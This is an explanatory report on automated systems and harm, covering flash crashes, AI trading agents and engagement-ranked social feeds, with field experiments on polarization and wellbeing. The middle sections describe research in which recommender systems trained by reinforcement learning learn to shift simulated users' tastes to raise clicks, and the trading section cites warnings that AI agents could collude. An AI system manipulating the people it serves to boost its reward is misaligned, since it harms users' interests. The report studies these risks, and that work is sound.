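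In October 2014, the prices of US Treasury notes, a form of government debt, soared for six minutes and fell back over the next six, for no apparent reason. This suggests that a sudden swing does not need an obvious trigger such as Waddell & Reed's sale.

Perrow's theory is better at explaining why accidents happen than at predicting how bad they will be. Min and Borch cite estimates that about 14 small flash crashes occur on an average US trading day. If that is right, such accidents are indeed normal, but most go largely unnoticed. They also say that the safeguards of 2010 failed to stop local failures from "bringing down the entire financial system". That is an exaggeration, since the main indices closed only about 3% lower that day.

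A rival school studies organizations that do dangerous work for years with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. It attributes their record to habits like reporting small faults early and letting the most expert person take charge in a crisis, regardless of rank. To see whether trading firms could work this way, Min and Borch drew on 189 interviews at 141 institutions and repeatedly visited Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people whose machine-learning system devises its own trading strategies. The firms they interviewed generally tested strategies on past data, increased the sums at stake gradually, and had "kill switches" that cancel all of a firm's outstanding orders at once. Tyler Capital had done more than most to prevent accidents, but it still had incidents.

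Min and Borch recommend these habits, but they warn that careful firms can make a market less stable. If many firms use their kill switches at the same time, buying interest disappears, as it did when firms' systems paused on 6 May. Firms' own precautions can therefore prevent a failure like Knight Capital's, but preventing another flash crash also requires rules for the whole market.

### Warnings and simulations of AI trading agents

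Concern has since moved from fixed trading rules to AI agents that can devise and carry out strategies with little supervision. This concern rests on forecasts, experiments and simulations, and no crash like that of 2010 has yet tested it. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this "could change quickly". Breeden warned that many agents responding in the same way to the same event could make a stressed market more volatile. The Bank of England is working on simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. It is also considering whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch for faulty AI models.

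The Bank's position has changed quickly. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In Reuters, Seers (2026) described Breeden's June speech as a possible break with years of insisting that existing rules were enough. By November, Hall was warning that trading agents could amplify volatility, threaten liquidity and even collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published the same month, says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups, but also that the UK financial system has been resilient.

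Some experimental evidence suggests that language models herd less than people do. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes work by Hansen and Lee, who gave language models a herding experiment that earlier researchers had run with finance professionals. Participants receive private information but can also follow the crowd. The models relied on their private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. They ignored it and copied others, which is called a cascade, in up to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. But Breeden's worry does not depend on imitation, because agents that never observe each other will still sell together if they share a model, a data source or a rule for cutting losses.

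Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a market of this kind, in which AI agents manage the savings of many individual clients. If *N* agents hold views with an average correlation of *ρ*, they are statistically equivalent to

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent investors. As *N* grows, this approaches 1/*ρ*. Kohli estimates *ρ* at about 0.5, partly because one provider accounts for 80.5% of chatbot use, so even millions of agents would be equivalent to about two investors.

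In the simulation, market-wide selling came from automatic risk rules rather than these shared views. Half the agents cut their clients' shareholdings when prices became volatile, and three in ten halved them after a 15% loss. The views mostly moved money around within the market, because an agent with a negative view of one share usually bought another. Counting only price falls caused by the agents, Kohli measured the five-day fall that would be exceeded only 1% of the time. It was 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as with older automated advisers that held the same views but reviewed each client only about once a month.

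Kohli also replayed past crashes with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points, on top of a fall of about 40%. In the 2008 replay, the lowest point was slightly higher than without them, because they sold early and bought back before the bottom. Dividing clients among ten equally popular AI providers made almost no difference to market-wide selling. Varying the risk rules, spreading sales over five days and capping the agents' trading during a rush together reduced that selling by 63%. Having several providers helped when one failed. False information fed to the dominant provider's agents lowered prices by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when it reached only one of ten equal providers.

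In the simulation, harm also grew with scale, but less than proportionally. When the agents' share of the market rose fifteenfold, from 1% to 15%, the extreme five-day fall rose about three and a half times, from 62 to 216 basis points. This follows largely from a standard assumption that prices move with the square root of the amount sold, so selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far. When Kohli instead assumed that prices move in proportion to sales and gave every agent the risk rules, the fall grew almost as fast as the agents' share, from 308 basis points at 5% of the market to 1,052 at 20%.

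These figures depend on a model of 20 large US companies, in which the agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. Kohli acknowledges that data on trading by real AI agents does not yet exist at scale. The model represents other investors only through a formula, in which the market absorbs 5% of any outstanding imbalance each day. It therefore assumes that the effects of a wave of selling will fade, so it can estimate how far prices might fall but not whether buyers would return as they did in 2010.

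### What made recovery possible

In 2010, the programs distorted prices but did not change the companies. Accenture had the same staff and clients at 2:50 as at 2:46, when its shares began falling to one cent. Traders could therefore check the price against facts outside the market, and those who spotted the error could make money by correcting it, so nobody had to organize them.

Stopping trading also did little harm, because few people suffer if they cannot trade shares for five seconds, or even for 15 minutes. The exchanges had a switch that could stop trading automatically, and they had a record of every trade, so they could cancel the worst ones that evening. Knight Capital's collapse later showed that one trading firm can usually replace another.

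Markets do not always have these advantages. According to the histories that Kohli cites, institutions in October 1987 were managing $60–90 billion of shares under "portfolio insurance", formulas that sold as prices fell. The Dow lost 22.6% in one day and took nearly two years to regain its earlier peak. Many investors had already thought shares were overpriced, so they had less reason than investors in 2010 to trust the old prices and buy.

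Outside finance, some or all of these advantages may be missing. An electricity grid cannot stop for 15 minutes without cutting off its users. Min and Borch compare automated markets to the missile-warning systems that Perrow discussed, in which each side's equipment monitors and reacts to the other's. Both are tightly coupled, but no authority can undo a missile strike the way exchanges cancelled some trades on the evening of the crash.

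## How feeds built to maximize engagement choose what people see

In 2010, traders could tell that Accenture's one-cent share price was wrong by comparing it with the company's actual business. Social media users can't check a feed this way, because there is no independent standard for the right order of posts.

Companies therefore need something they can measure, and most chose engagement. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that a company may want its users to be glad a year later that they joined, but it cannot trace that feeling to a single post. Clicks and comments give it feedback on every post it shows. They are also a measure of the attention that companies sell to advertisers, according to another Knight Institute publication.

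### From candidate posts to a ranked list

X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed. According to X (2026), the software first gathers candidates, which are recent posts by accounts the user follows and posts by strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before. To find posts by strangers, a model turns the user's history into a list of numbers and every post into a list of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results and keeps the posts with the highest totals. It then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts by accounts the user has blocked.

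This step has to be fast, so it can only be rough. The main scoring step is more careful and covers far fewer posts. Facebook put the number at 500 in a description quoted by Search Engine Journal.

For each remaining post, X's model, a neural network adapted from the language model Grok-1, then estimates the probability of 15 user actions. These include liking the post, replying to it, lingering on it, reporting it, and following or blocking its author. Narayanan says that most such models base their predictions on how similar users engaged with similar posts. The predictions are often wrong for any one person. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. But the predictions are accurate in the aggregate, so they can still determine which posts reach millions of people.

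The software then combines the predictions into a single number:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action),

where the sum runs over all the actions. Suppose that a like has a weight of 1, a comment has a weight of 15 and nothing else counts. One post has a 0.20 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a comment, so it scores 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. Another has a 0.05 chance of each, so it scores 0.05 + 0.75 = 0.80. The second post ranks first, though only a quarter as many people would like it.

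With the same predictions, the first post would rank higher if a comment were worth less than 3.75. A model can estimate how likely a comment is, but the company has to decide how much a comment should count. Weights can also be negative. If a report had a weight of −100, a 1% chance of one would take a point off the second post's score, leaving it at −0.20. X gives blocks, mutes and reports negative weights, but its description of the system does not include the values. Negative feedback also counted heavily in the earlier version of the code that Twitter released in 2023, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*.

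Before showing the feed, X's software lowers the scores of posts by an author who already appears in the list, adjusts the scores of posts by strangers, and picks the highest-scoring posts. A final filter removes spam and violent posts.

The user then scrolls, and the system adds everything the user does to the history the model uses for its next predictions. Companies also use these records to retrain their models, but engineers have to correct for skews in the data. For example, people pay more attention to the top of a feed, so a click on the first post is weaker evidence of their tastes than a click on the tenth. Companies also get little data about posts a feed never shows, which is one reason they mix in some unfamiliar material.

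### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook rebuilt its News Feed around a score of this kind in 2018. Much of what outsiders know about the change comes from more than 1,300 internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists those that the news site Gizmodo has published.

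Likes, comments and reshares on Facebook fell through 2017, and people wrote fewer posts of their own. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced that the feed would favour interaction with friends and family, which research suggested was better for people than passively watching videos. Memos obtained for the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) show that staff were also worried about the fall in engagement.

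The company called the new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like counted for 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text for 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare for 30, twice the weight of a comment in the example above. The company then multiplied the total by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. In the example, a multiplier of 0.3 would cut the second post's score from 0.80 to 0.24, putting it below a close friend's post whose score was not reduced.

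Staff built the first version in just over a month, according to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's report for CNN Business from the same collection. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful. They also studied experiments in which some people's posts got extra likes or comments, to estimate how many more posts each kind of response would prompt. A comment's weight therefore partly reflected how well comments kept people posting, which is different from how much people valued them. Many of the people surveyed placed little value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with at least five different words added could earn the full 30 points.

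The change worked by Facebook's own measures, since comments fell less steeply and more people used the site each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, as the company had predicted, but Metz saw a 2019 note that listed time spent looking at the feed among the figures that rose.

In surveys that summer, many users told Facebook that their feeds had got worse. In the autumn, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook executive that the most divisive posts were now the ones that spread. A BuzzFeed list of things white people are guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. In November 2018, a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments beneath them were more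 negative. Other staff wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares".

Political parties complained too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

BuzzFeed and the parties both had reasons to blame the algorithm. BuzzFeed's overall traffic in the first half of 2018 was 13% lower than in the previous six months, and the parties had lost reach for their positive posts. Nobody compared the Polish party with a similar one that the change did not affect. A former Facebook employee interviewed by Newton in *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* warned that many of the documents are posts and comment threads, which any employee could write, even one who knew little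 about the subject. Facebook's spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. The documents are therefore good evidence of which weights Facebook used and what its staff feared, but weaker evidence of how much anger the change caused.

### Which fixes Facebook accepted

Facebook acted quickly when the new score reduced usage. In April 2018, staff found that Facebook was losing daily Android users in India because of it. By the end of September, they had identified 11 countries where the feed would rely less on MSI and include more video.

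Changes aimed at harmful posts took longer. In April 2019, a data scientist proposed limiting posts that had travelled through long chains of reshares. Staff later focused on "downstream MSI", a part of the score that estimated how people further along the chain would respond. It could raise a post in someone's feed because the post was likely to start an argument among people they had never met. Early tests showed that reducing this part of the score for political and health posts slowed the spread of false ones, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

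The team then asked to extend the change to other subjects. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team and presented the plan, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if it reduced MSI by much. In August 2021, more than a year later, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

Facebook also changed the weights, cutting a reshare to 1.5 points in 2020. The angry reaction had started at 5 points, like other reactions, but Facebook had already cut it to 1.5 and planned to cut it to zero that October. According to a planning document that Metz saw, staff asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

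Comments kept a high weight. Narayanan thinks this fix quite possibly backfired too, because posting something divisive is a reliable way to get comments, but no published document shows whether it did. In another attempt, Facebook used surveys to train a model to recognize posts that users considered "bad for the world". The first version reduced objectionable posts but also made people open the app less often, so Facebook used a weaker one.

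Turning ranking off would have had drawbacks for users as well as for the company. According to an employee's presentation from May 2018, released by Gizmodo, usage dropped immediately wherever Facebook disabled ranking. In 2016, before it introduced ranking, Instagram found that users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. A feed can hardly avoid having some method of choosing posts, and listing the newest first favours people who post often.

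### How engagement fails as a proxy

Engagement can be misleading even when nobody tries to exploit it, because people often respond to posts they do not value. An angry three-sentence comment under the BuzzFeed list raises its score as much as a grateful comment of the same length raises the score of a friend's wedding photographs. Reactions are ambiguous too. In Myanmar, people took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult, but for years the ranking counted it the same as a heart.

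Companies make this problem worse by preferring the signals they have most of. YouTube's researchers wrote in 2016 that they trained their model on whether people finished videos, rather than on thumbs-up clicks or surveys, because they had far more data on viewing. Such signals reflect quick, almost automatic reactions. If someone finishes an infuriating video and later regrets watching it, the viewing data shows only that they finished it.

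Changing the signal a feed uses to rank content can fix one problem and leave others. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, which filled the site with misleading and sexualized preview images. It then switched to expected viewing time, so a click counted for little if the viewer quickly left. But viewing time still doesn't distinguish videos people are glad they watched from those they regret watching.

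In a note quoted in Gizmodo's *Facebook employees wonder if their algorithmic feed is good for users*, one Facebook employee wrote that ranking posts by engagement risks favouring problematic ones, because they are often more engaging than others.

Creators also adapt to the score. Before 2018, a post with many comments may often have been one that friends cared about. Once comments brought a larger audience, publishers had a reason to seek them, and the number of comments became a worse guide to what people cared about. In the worked example, suppose the first post's author rewrites it so that nobody likes it but the chance of a comment rises from 0.01 to 0.03. Its score rises from 0.35 to 0.45. The Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to attack their opponents, but that "you use what works".

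Better measurement helps more with the first problem than with the second. Surveys can show that people regret certain videos, and a company can lower those videos' scores. But creators can then aim for the new score, and retraining teaches the model to recognize whatever they produce next. The feed can become angrier without anyone wanting it to. The software predicts actions and sorts posts with no plan to change anyone, while publishers and parties competing for attention do the planning. Feeds can do harm this way without agency, whether or not Russell is right that they learn to alter their users.

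### Whether a feed could learn to change its users

Russell's claim depends on what the training rewards. A one-step system is rewarded only for the user's response to the current post. If that post also changes the user's tastes, any later benefit isn't counted toward the post's reward. Long-horizon reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used in the pricing programs described earlier, does count later benefits, so the software can learn to choose posts that get fewer clicks now but lead to more later.

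Consider a hypothetical user who clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones. Suppose that seeing eight right-wing posts would annoy this user enough to click on 60% of left-wing posts from then on. A one-step system shows only left-wing posts and would average 12 clicks from 30 posts. A system that shows eight right-wing posts followed by 22 left-wing ones would average 0.8 + 13.2 = 14 clicks.

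*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a simulation in which software recommended 30 political posts to each simulated user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. Seeing posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own. The software was not given this rule, and its only data on users was their clicks.

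The software learned to exploit the rule anyway. With left-leaning users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side they were on, and most of the second quarter showing them right-wing posts. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-leaning users. The software could not polarize centrists in the simulation, and it showed them what they already liked. The pattern also appeared with simulated users it had not been trained on.

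Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. Under their definition, a system exploits tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations did not change users' preferences. Tampering did little better than a crude strategy that picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with the most successful one. Yet the software learned to tamper each time the researchers retrained it. Training may therefore miss a harmless strategy that would achieve similar results.

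Carroll and colleagues compared one-step and long-horizon systems using simulated users whose tastes could drift. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, which made them easier to please. The long-horizon system moved most users to one such set of tastes and produced 7.49 units of engagement, compared with 5.71 for the one-step system.

The researchers then scored the same recommendations against users' original tastes. The one-step system scored 1.99 and the long-horizon system −0.08. The long-horizon system's users were enjoying posts that would have been worth nothing to them before the feed changed their tastes. Adding a penalty for changing tastes raised that system's score on the original tastes to 6.21 but lowered its engagement to 5.28.

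The one-step system moved tastes in the same direction, but less. A system with no incentive to change people can still change them as a side effect, because what people see affects what they come to like. However, it will not show people items they are less likely to click now in order to make them easier to please later.

### Why one-step training may not be enough

Even that restraint can fail if another process selects among one-step systems. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied algorithms that change the data they will later receive, for example by changing their users or driving some away. They argue that a training method can hide the incentive to do this from the software, and that a seemingly harmless change to the method can reveal it.

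In one of their tests, a program repeatedly chooses whether to take an extra half point now and lose a full point in the next round. A program trained only on the current round should always take the half point, and with ordinary training it did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, programs that gave up the half point often replaced the others, because their earlier choices had raised their scores by the time the programs were compared. Each program still learned from one round at a time, but the selection favoured programs that did well over several rounds.

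A similar effect appeared in a toy news feed, where seeing a topic always increased a user's interest in it. Population-based training made the system's predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests shift faster and further. The extra shift appeared only in systems that were right more than 60% of the time, so in this simulation greater accuracy brought more unwanted influence. Moving the systems between separate groups of users, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but not in the news feed.

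Companies' own experiments might also select for feeds that change their users. Narayanan describes how platforms show different versions of a feed to random groups of users and track how often each group returns. Most of these tests are short, but Facebook ran one on notifications for a year. If a company keeps whichever version brings more people back, it may keep one that does so by changing their tastes, even if every version predicts only the next action. This would require some versions to affect people's tastes differently from others, and Krueger and colleagues did not test it.

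### Simulated users and real feeds

In all three simulations, the researchers built in a way for recommendations to change users. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a heavily simplified version of an effect from studies in which seeing opposing views made some people more polarized. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting where a long-horizon system would benefit from shifting users' preferences. The results show that systems trained with standard methods can learn to exploit such an opportunity, but not how often one exists among real people, whose tastes also depend on friends, work and events that no feed controls.

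Platforms do use reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues cite work led by YouTube, Meta and others that improved real recommendation systems. But using the method does not prove that a system has learned to manipulate anyone, and in 2022 they wrote that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. X's published formula adds up predicted responses to a single post and contains no term for later changes in a user's tastes. X could still favour long-term use by how it weights those responses, for example by giving a high weight to following a new author.

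The Facebook documents are about a deployed feed, but the changes they describe came from managers setting weights and publishers responding to those weights. Experiments on real people can address the separate question of whether feeds have measurably changed their users' views or well-being.

Carroll and colleagues propose testing a feed for this kind of influence before its release. A company would train a model of how its users' tastes change, using records of what they saw and chose, and then run the new feed on simulated users. In their experiments, the estimates were sometimes far from the true values but still ranked the feeds in the right order. The researchers could check this because they had set the simulated users' preferences themselves. With real users, a company could check only whether the model predicted people's choices, since it has no direct record of what they prefer.

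## What experiments and field studies show about harm from engagement feeds

Researchers have tested real feeds in two main ways. Some compare the posts that different ranking methods would show the same person. Others randomly assign people to different feeds, or to a break from the platform, and survey them days or weeks later. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so the feed is the likely cause if they later differ by more than chance would explain.

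Many of these studies report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary between people or posts. If scores follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.1 SD moves an average person past about 4% of the others, and a rise of 0.5 SD past about 19%.

### What feeds amplify

In February 2023, a browser extension installed by 806 Twitter users recorded the first ten tweets the site's algorithm had chosen for each of them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared these with the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants rated the tweets from both lists in a single random order.

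The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than those in the other list, by 0.47 SD, and more hostility between political camps, by 0.24 SD. Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75 SD. Reading the algorithm's tweets made participants angrier by 0.27 SD and made them feel worse about the opposing side by 0.17 SD. Both lists came from the same person's account, so the choice of whom to follow can't explain the differences.

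Participants also said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Overall they rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher, by 0.06 SD, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower than those in the chronological list. Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site, so for political tweets, Twitter's measure of success conflicted with what users said they wanted.

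The researchers then built a third list from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and hostile, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by stated preference might therefore make feeds more pleasant but also more one-sided. But the researchers chose from only about twenty tweets per person, and a platform choosing from millions might find polite posts from the other side that people would welcome.

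In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the algorithm's influence from the viewer's own taste. They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of US desktop users. Most of the histories came from people who watched far-right channels. For each history, four automated accounts watched the first 60 videos. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed only YouTube's suggestions; one picked the top sidebar video, one a random sidebar video and one a random homepage video.

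The accounts that followed suggestions ended up with less partisan videos than the real people did. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. In a second test, accounts with a far-right history switched to watching moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, though a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

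These results describe YouTube in early 2023. The company had changed its algorithm in 2019 and said the change cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%, but outside researchers cannot rerun the old version. The algorithm may also have shaped the real histories, since viewers could have received its suggestions for years before the study began. The method can detect whether suggestions push people beyond their present tastes, but not how those tastes formed.

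The Twitter and YouTube findings can be reconciled because the two teams used different baselines. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's algorithm with an unsorted list of tweets from accounts people followed, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared YouTube's with the videos people had watched. An algorithm could easily pick content that is angrier than what a typical followed account posts but milder than what a committed partisan seeks out.

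### The 2020 election experiments

The largest tests of political effects came from a partnership between Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and outside academics during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned more than 20,000 people on each platform to either the usual algorithm or a feed with the newest posts first. The experiment ran from late September to late December.

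The chronological feed greatly reduced the time people spent on both platforms. On Facebook, it cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, in how far apart people were on issues, or in hostility towards the opposing party (affective polarization).

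Two related experiments on Facebook also found no effect on polarization. One removed all reshared posts from people's feeds. The other cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, which produced no measurable change in any of the eight attitudes the researchers had listed in advance.

A later objection to the first experiment is that Facebook changed the feed used for comparison. After the election, Facebook made 63 emergency changes to its algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud, and Guess and colleagues did not mention this in their paper. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used separate Facebook data in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by around 24% in this period.

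The emergency changes probably explain only part of the difference between the two feeds. Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If it was 10% of the chronological feed, it was about 5.9% of the algorithmic feed. Undoing a 24% cut would raise that to about 7.8%, which is still below 10%. This estimate is rough and could be well off, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the emergency changes covered only the second half of the experiment.

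The objection is stronger against the finding on attitudes. People in the comparison group were using a feed that Facebook had deliberately made less inflammatory, so the experiment may understate the effect of Facebook's normal ranking. The like-minded-sources experiment can't resolve this because it ran over the same dates. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been open about the changes.

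### Two experiments on X

Two later studies of X found political effects. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics notes in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) that experiments on a platform's features usually need its cooperation, which companies rarely give, but both teams found ways to work without it.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension they had built to rearrange each person's feed as it loaded. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence or distrust of the other side, and flagged posts with at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds. The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 users, who spent three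 days with their normal feeds and seven with altered ones.

One group's extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed, so people saw 91% fewer of them than their comparison group did. Their feelings towards the other party were 2.11 degrees warmer afterwards, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A second group saw 23% more flagged posts and ended up 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that changes of this size equal about three years of the recent growth in hostility between US parties.

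Both estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first group and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the second. Oddly, a 23% increase in hostile posts had about as much effect as a 91% cut. People may be more sensitive to extra hostile posts than to missing ones, or the similarity may be due to chance. Anger and sadness changed while people were scrolling, but a survey the day after the experiment found no significant difference in either. Nobody checked whether the change in feelings towards the other party lasted beyond that day.

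This experiment tested the effect of hostile posts but did not compare X's algorithm with an alternative. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared X's algorithmic feed with its chronological one, using 4,965 US users over seven weeks in the summer of 2023. X let users choose either feed, and the researchers paid each participant to use one assigned at random. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the study could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

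Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed made their political opinions more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Of those switched, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed, and 40.9% did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33.4%. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions, and neither switch changed party loyalty or affective polarization.

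The algorithmic feed showed more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer than half as many from news organizations. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in a chronological feed too. The researchers think turning the algorithm off had no effect because it had already changed whom people followed.

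Another explanation is that the two groups differed from the start. The algorithmic feed was X's default, so people on the chronological feed had deliberately switched to it, and they were older and more educated on average. The results held after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. The opinion changes appeared mainly among Republicans and independents.

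Whether a conservative shift counts as harm depends on the reader's politics. It is relevant here because users' opinions changed without their choosing it. The direction of the shift may be specific to X in 2023, although *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* describes tests with automated accounts that found a Republican skew in TikTok's recommendations too.

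### Why the political results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment changed. On Facebook, Guess and colleagues removed the algorithm for people who had probably used it for years. When Gauthier and colleagues did the same on X, they also found no effect. They found an effect only when they introduced the algorithm to people who had been avoiding it.

The experiments also measured different things. Party loyalty and dislike of the other party are long-standing for most adults, while opinions about a current investigation or a foreign leader may depend on recent news. Only Piccardi and colleagues changed feelings towards the other party, by targeting the posts most likely to affect those feelings. Switching to a chronological feed is much less targeted. On Facebook it removed uncivil posts but added untrustworthy ones, and the two effects could have partly cancelled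 out.

X feeds also contain a larger share of political content than Facebook feeds. Gauthier and colleagues classed about half of the posts in their participants' feeds as political. According to Iyer, links to political news made up about 3.9% of what US adults saw on Facebook in 2020. The Facebook figure leaves out political posts without links, so the two are not directly comparable, but a change in ranking probably alters a Facebook user's political reading much less than an X user's.

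Very short exposure to one-sided recommendations seems to have little effect. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes experiments on a realistic imitation of YouTube, in which people chose up to five videos in one sitting. For some people, three of every four suggestions took the same political side as the video they had just watched, while others got an even mix. The difference had only limited effects on their attitudes.

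Together, the experiments suggest that feeds can shift some political opinions by about a tenth of a standard deviation within weeks, and that removing a feed's algorithm does not quickly reverse the shift. They provide little evidence that ranking alone turns moderates into extremists.

### Wellbeing

Most experiments on wellbeing ask people to leave a platform altogether. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). The users who deactivated had subjective wellbeing about 0.09 standard deviations higher than those who kept their accounts. They also knew less about the news and had less polarized views on political issues.

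The 2020 partnership with Meta repeated the test on a larger scale, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Some deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the election, and the rest for only the first of those weeks. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that the longer break, compared with the shorter one, improved a combined score for happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations on Facebook and 0.041 on Instagram. On a bell curve, either improvement would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

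Even these small benefits may have little to do with ranking. Someone who leaves Facebook gives up arguments, advertisements, photographs and an hour or so of phone use, as well as the algorithm that orders the posts. People also know whether they have left, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. Gauthier and colleagues changed only the feed setting on X and found no significant effect on wellbeing.

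A feed could seriously harm a few people with little effect on the averages. Suppose a feed lowers the wellbeing of one user in a hundred by 2 SD, a severe decline, and has no effect on the rest. Average wellbeing would fall by 0.02 SD, and most of these experiments would be too small to detect that. The participants were also adults, whereas the public debate is mainly about children and teenagers.

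### The youth-harm trials

In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for a young user's social media addiction. NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that the damages were $6 million and that the jury cited designs that kept users hooked. Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube appealed within days (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

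The jury was answering a different question from the experimenters. In a civil case of this kind, jurors decide whether a company's conduct more likely than not played a substantial part in one person's injury. They hear about that person's life and may consider how much the company knew and whether it gave enough warning. They judge the platform's design as a whole, which can include notifications and endless scrolling as well as ranking.

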